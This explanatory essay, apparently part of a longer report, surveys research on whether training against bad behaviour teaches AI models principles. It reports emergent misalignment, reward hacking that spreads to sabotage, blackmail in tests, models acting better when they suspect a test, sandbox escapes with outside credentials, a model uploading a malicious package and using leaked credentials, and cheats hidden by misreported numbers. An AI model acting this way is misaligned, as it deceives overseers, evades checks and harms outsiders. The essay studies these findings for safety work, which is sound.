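Studies of repair have better controls. On all 165 GAIA tasks, Self-Direction recovered 27.7% of the initial failures. Agents that kept their lessons in a shared text file recovered 18.1%, and those that trained one adapter on all the failures together recovered 16.7%. When the researchers deliberately loaded the least similar adapter, recovery fell to 9.6%, lower than with a plain retry. The content of a lesson therefore mattered, and a badly matched one did harm. The 27.7% includes seven tasks that the agent solved on its final attempt without an adapter. The adapters alone recovered 20.8%, so their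 advantage over the text file may be small.

The adapters that transferred best seem to have captured a procedure that the old and new tasks shared. One came from a failed attempt to count a researcher's publications. On a later question about the number of edits to a Wikipedia page, the agent first answered 2,610, but with the adapter it gave the correct answer, 2,732. Both tasks require going through every page of a long list before counting. The adapter had failed to repair the task it came from, yet in one test it preceded 14 successful retries on later tasks. Some of those retries might have succeeded without it, but a lesson that fails to repair its own task may still help on others.

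## Does training against a bad behaviour teach a model a principle?

The lessons that agents wrote after failed tasks were often too specific to those tasks to help elsewhere. Developers run a similar risk when they train a model against harmful behaviour, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. The model might learn not to coerce people, or it might learn to avoid coercion only in scenarios like those in its training. A test built from similar scenarios can't distinguish the two.

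### Narrow examples with broad effects

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asked for code and the assistant wrote code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Afterwards, about 20% of the model's answers to a set of questions unrelated to code were hostile or harmful, including some arguments that AI should rule over people. The original model never gave such answers to these questions.

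Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend and would reject. The effect differs from a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into obeying harmful requests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse a direct request for harm while giving worse answers to open-ended questions.

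In the most informative control, the user asked for insecure code of the same kind, for a class on computer security. A model trained on these exchanges also learned to write insecure code, but it did not become hostile in other conversations. The flaws in the code alone therefore can't explain the broad change. The original exchanges differed in that the assistant was harming a user who trusted it.

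Later researchers produced the same effect in several families of models, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Even a very small adapter was enough. In the notation used earlier for Self-Direction's adapters, its B had a single column and its A a single row.

Examples don't have to be harmful to cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for solos on an out-of-tune recorder. This caused some misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. They suggest that the model perceives bad intent in the unusual answers and moves away from its usual helpful character. That is a guess about the model's internals, but it would explain why harmless examples and insecure code have similar effects.

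Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the broad change varies from one test question to another, so it is not a consistent principle of doing harm. The model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would draw bad answers, so the outcome depends on the model's existing associations as well as on the training examples.

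### Changing what the examples imply

If an example's effect depends on what it implies about the assistant, developers should be able to change the effect without changing the assistant's response. Inoculation prompting does this with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. Researchers use the prompt to request the unwanted behaviour during training, then remove the prompt before testing.

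Tan and colleagues first tried this on harmless traits. They rewrote the answers to school maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model learned both habits and carried them over to ordinary conversation. When they included "You always speak in Spanish" in the training prompt, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. When they included an instruction to use capitals instead, it learned Spanish without the capitals.

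Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1%, training it to imitate that word with a step size of 1 raises the word's logit by 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. If the prompt has already raised the probability to 95%, the same example raises the logit by only 0.05. The model then has little left to learn about speaking Spanish, but it still has to learn the capitals.

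Tan and colleagues then trained models with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three sets of examples that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tests and unusual tastes. In all three cases, the model showed much less misalignment once they removed the prompt. It still wrote insecure code, so the prompt had reduced the broader misalignment without removing the narrow habit. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention any flaw in the code had no such effect, so the benefit came from what the prompt said and not just from adding text.

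Inoculated models very rarely gave misaligned answers under ordinary conditions, but some system prompts about code security brought the misalignment back. The training may have tied the behaviour to certain contexts without removing it.

Tan and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, but in November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar result with reinforcement learning. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned a reward. Exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a good score is called reward hacking. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but did not develop the wider misconduct.

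All of these models learned to behave badly, whereas a developer normally wants to teach good behaviour. The experiments show that a few thousand narrow examples can change a model's general character, but not that corrections spread as widely as bad examples do.

### Corrections that stay narrow

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried to correct their misbehaving model with ordinary safety training, which rewarded good responses to chat-like prompts. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested it only in chat would have thought the problem was gone. Safety training on more varied prompts worked better.

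Anthropic had encountered the same problem in its released Claude 4 models, which sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. Kutasov and colleagues now think the most likely explanation is that the safety training did not cover such situations, rather than that it or other training encouraged the behaviour. Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations without tools, which had been enough when people mainly used the models for chat.

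One test by Kutasov and colleagues suggests that the lesson was narrow. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from science fiction about how an AI behaves. Its good behaviour depended partly on the AI being called Claude, whereas a principle against sabotage would apply under any name.

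Small changes to the training made it transfer somewhat better. The researchers added tool descriptions to existing safety conversations and varied the system prompts more, without changing the users' requests. Although the model never needed the tools, its behaviour in tests with tools improved faster than it did with training on the original conversations, by a small but significant amount.

### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

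Kutasov and colleagues then compared different ways of teaching Claude Sonnet 4 to resist temptation. They tested it with honeypots, scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Most of the training scenarios were honeypots similar to those in the tests. In another set, the user was tempted instead of the model. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked the model for advice.

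| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning and more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is the closest to plain correction. The model was trained on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to do almost exactly what the tests would tempt it to do, and misconduct fell by only seven points. To produce the examples in the third row, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and respect established rules, then removed them before training. These responses explained why the assistant was refusing, while responses produced without the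 instructions had often just carried on with the task.

The results were similar when the researchers limited every set to 8,000 examples, so a larger number of examples does not explain the gain. But the responses with reasoning probably differed in other ways too. The extra instructions specified what the model should value, so the responses may have expressed better values as well as explaining them. A good explanation in a response also does not prove that the explanation guided the model's choice.

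The last row is better evidence of transfer. In training, the model gave advice in a conversation, but in the tests it faced the dilemma itself and had to act using tools. It reached the same low rate with a fraction of the text, and did better in a broader audit than the models trained on honeypots. The low rate depended on having a model rewrite each response to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution. When the researchers skipped that step, misconduct was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

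Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios close to the tests, and the model hardly ever blackmailed anyone when tested. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on scenarios close to the tests.

Training can also convey principles without showing the model examples of its own conduct. Kutasov and colleagues lowered a model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

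None of this is evidence that models learn principles from their own errors. Kutasov and colleagues removed the examples in which the assistant gave in to temptation, so the model imitated only good responses. They compared training on examples of good behaviour alone with training on examples that also gave a reason for it. The result resembles the finding that erroneous examples help students more when lessons explain the errors.

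In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried to teach principles more directly. They trained OpenAI's o3 to recall and reason about written principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information, before it acted. In 26 kinds of test unlike the training, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model often recognised that it was being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself made covert action less likely. They could not tell how much of the fall came from the principles, so the results are not strong evidence of far transfer.

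### When a model suspects a test

The same doubt applies to one of the largest recent improvements. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 on tests that put Anthropic's models in a closed-off computing environment (a sandbox) with deliberately weak barriers. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Its output also included suspicions of being in a test more often than that of other recent Claude models.

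Suspicion matters if a model behaves better when it thinks somebody is testing it. Let s be the share of cases in which it suspects a test, b its rate of bad behaviour in those cases and u its rate in the others. Then:

observed rate = s × b + (1 − s) × u

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects it is being tested and 30% of the time when it does not. If it suspects this in 90% of tests but only 10% of its real work, it will misbehave in 3.9% of tests and 27.1% of real work. The low test score would be accurate for the tests but a poor guide to the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

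To apply the formula to Mythos 5.2, we would need to know how often it suspects a test and how much that changes its behaviour. Anthropic has published an estimate related to the first. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal states to examine transcripts of behavioural audits, and a judge scored the evidence. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice. Among earlier models, the figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does, or in which direction.

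Awareness at that rate could not account for the whole improvement. If Mythos 5.2 had behaved perfectly in 43% of the sandbox scenarios and as badly as Mythos 5 in the rest, it would have gone outside the sandbox in about 22% of them (0.57 × 39%), not 3.1%. Opus 5.5 also had a low rate, 3.3%, and showed less sign of awareness in the audits. However, the 43% comes from different tests, and a lower score from the judge could mean weak evidence of awareness rather than its absence, so the share could be much higher in the sandbox.

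*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small experiment with a honeypot in which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards against misuse. Adding one line to the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

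Fable 5.2 therefore seems to have become better at using information that it is being tested. Without the added line, it also cheated less than Fable 5.1, so its behaviour may have improved too, unless it already suspected a test in some of those runs. The line could also have worked as a reminder of what good behaviour is. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

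Another of peralice's observations fits narrow correction better than a principle of honesty. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the honeypots, but it exploited a flawed grader in an ordinary programming task. In some honeypots, it also described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, which hid the cheating at first. Overall, it seemed to lie and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

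Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. It then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real.

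Anthropic reran parts of this episode with altered evidence. Stronger evidence that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever would let it continue the task. A model that had learned a principle against harming outsiders would have become more careful as the risk of real harm grew.

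When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 before its release, analyses of the model's internal states indicated that it was aware its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them, so lack of knowledge was probably not the main problem. A model, like a person, can recognise that a principle applies without acting on it.

Anthropic's tests before release found no misconduct this severe, because they had never combined mixed evidence about whether the environment was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. The company has since added such cases. In a replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated. They were right this time, so the result doesn't show what they would do on real systems.

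These tests will also become less informative if developers train models on similar scenarios, as happened with blackmail and Sonnet 4.5. Cases that appear in neither the training nor the usual tests would give better evidence. Anthropic reports one such result, in which adding more varied safety tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. Anthropic could not find a single cause for the bias in Mythos 5, and rates of biased reasoning had not risen during reinforcement learning.

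### Seeing somebody else's cheat rejected

When agents work in teams, rejecting one agent's cheat could also show the others that cheating isn't rewarded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

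Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. It cheated 7% of the time when working alone and 94% of the time in a team whose shared record included a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Many agents still cheated when the record marked the cheat they saw as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34%) cheated themselves. In another, the record first showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, then added that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the teammate. This reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

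A visible rejection did not prevent cheating in the reviewer experiment, but the 34% doesn't prove that seeing a rejected cheat encourages cheating. The agents might have cheated about as often without seeing it. In a different experiment, 33% of agents cheated when the record was still empty, after reading that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests.

One reason may be that the rejected cheat still showed agents a method. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, but the record contained code that passed it. Agents could see that a reviewer had rejected the submission, but not why, or what to do instead. They could conclude that the cheat needed better disguise, or that another reviewer might accept it. They had received outcome feedback on someone else's error and had to infer the general lesson themselves.

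Cheating also carried over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem's record cheated 70% of the time on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% when the first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore depended on having the earlier conversation in context. The agents' weights never changed, so they had not learned to cheat the way MacDiarmid's model had.

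A warning reduced cheating more than a rejection did, provided it came early enough. When the record did not label the cheat as accepted or rejected, 54 of 84 agents cheated. That number fell to 18 of 84 when an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% cheated after the same warning when the record showed the cheat as accepted.

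The warning gave a reason that would apply to any solution aimed at the faulty test, whereas a rejection applied to one submission. The warning also repeated the rule just before the agents acted, and that reminder alone might have been enough. An experiment could separate the effect of the reason from that of the reminder by comparing a warning that only restates the rule with one that also explains why the test is wrong, then giving the agents a new kind of task in which they could cheat in a different way.
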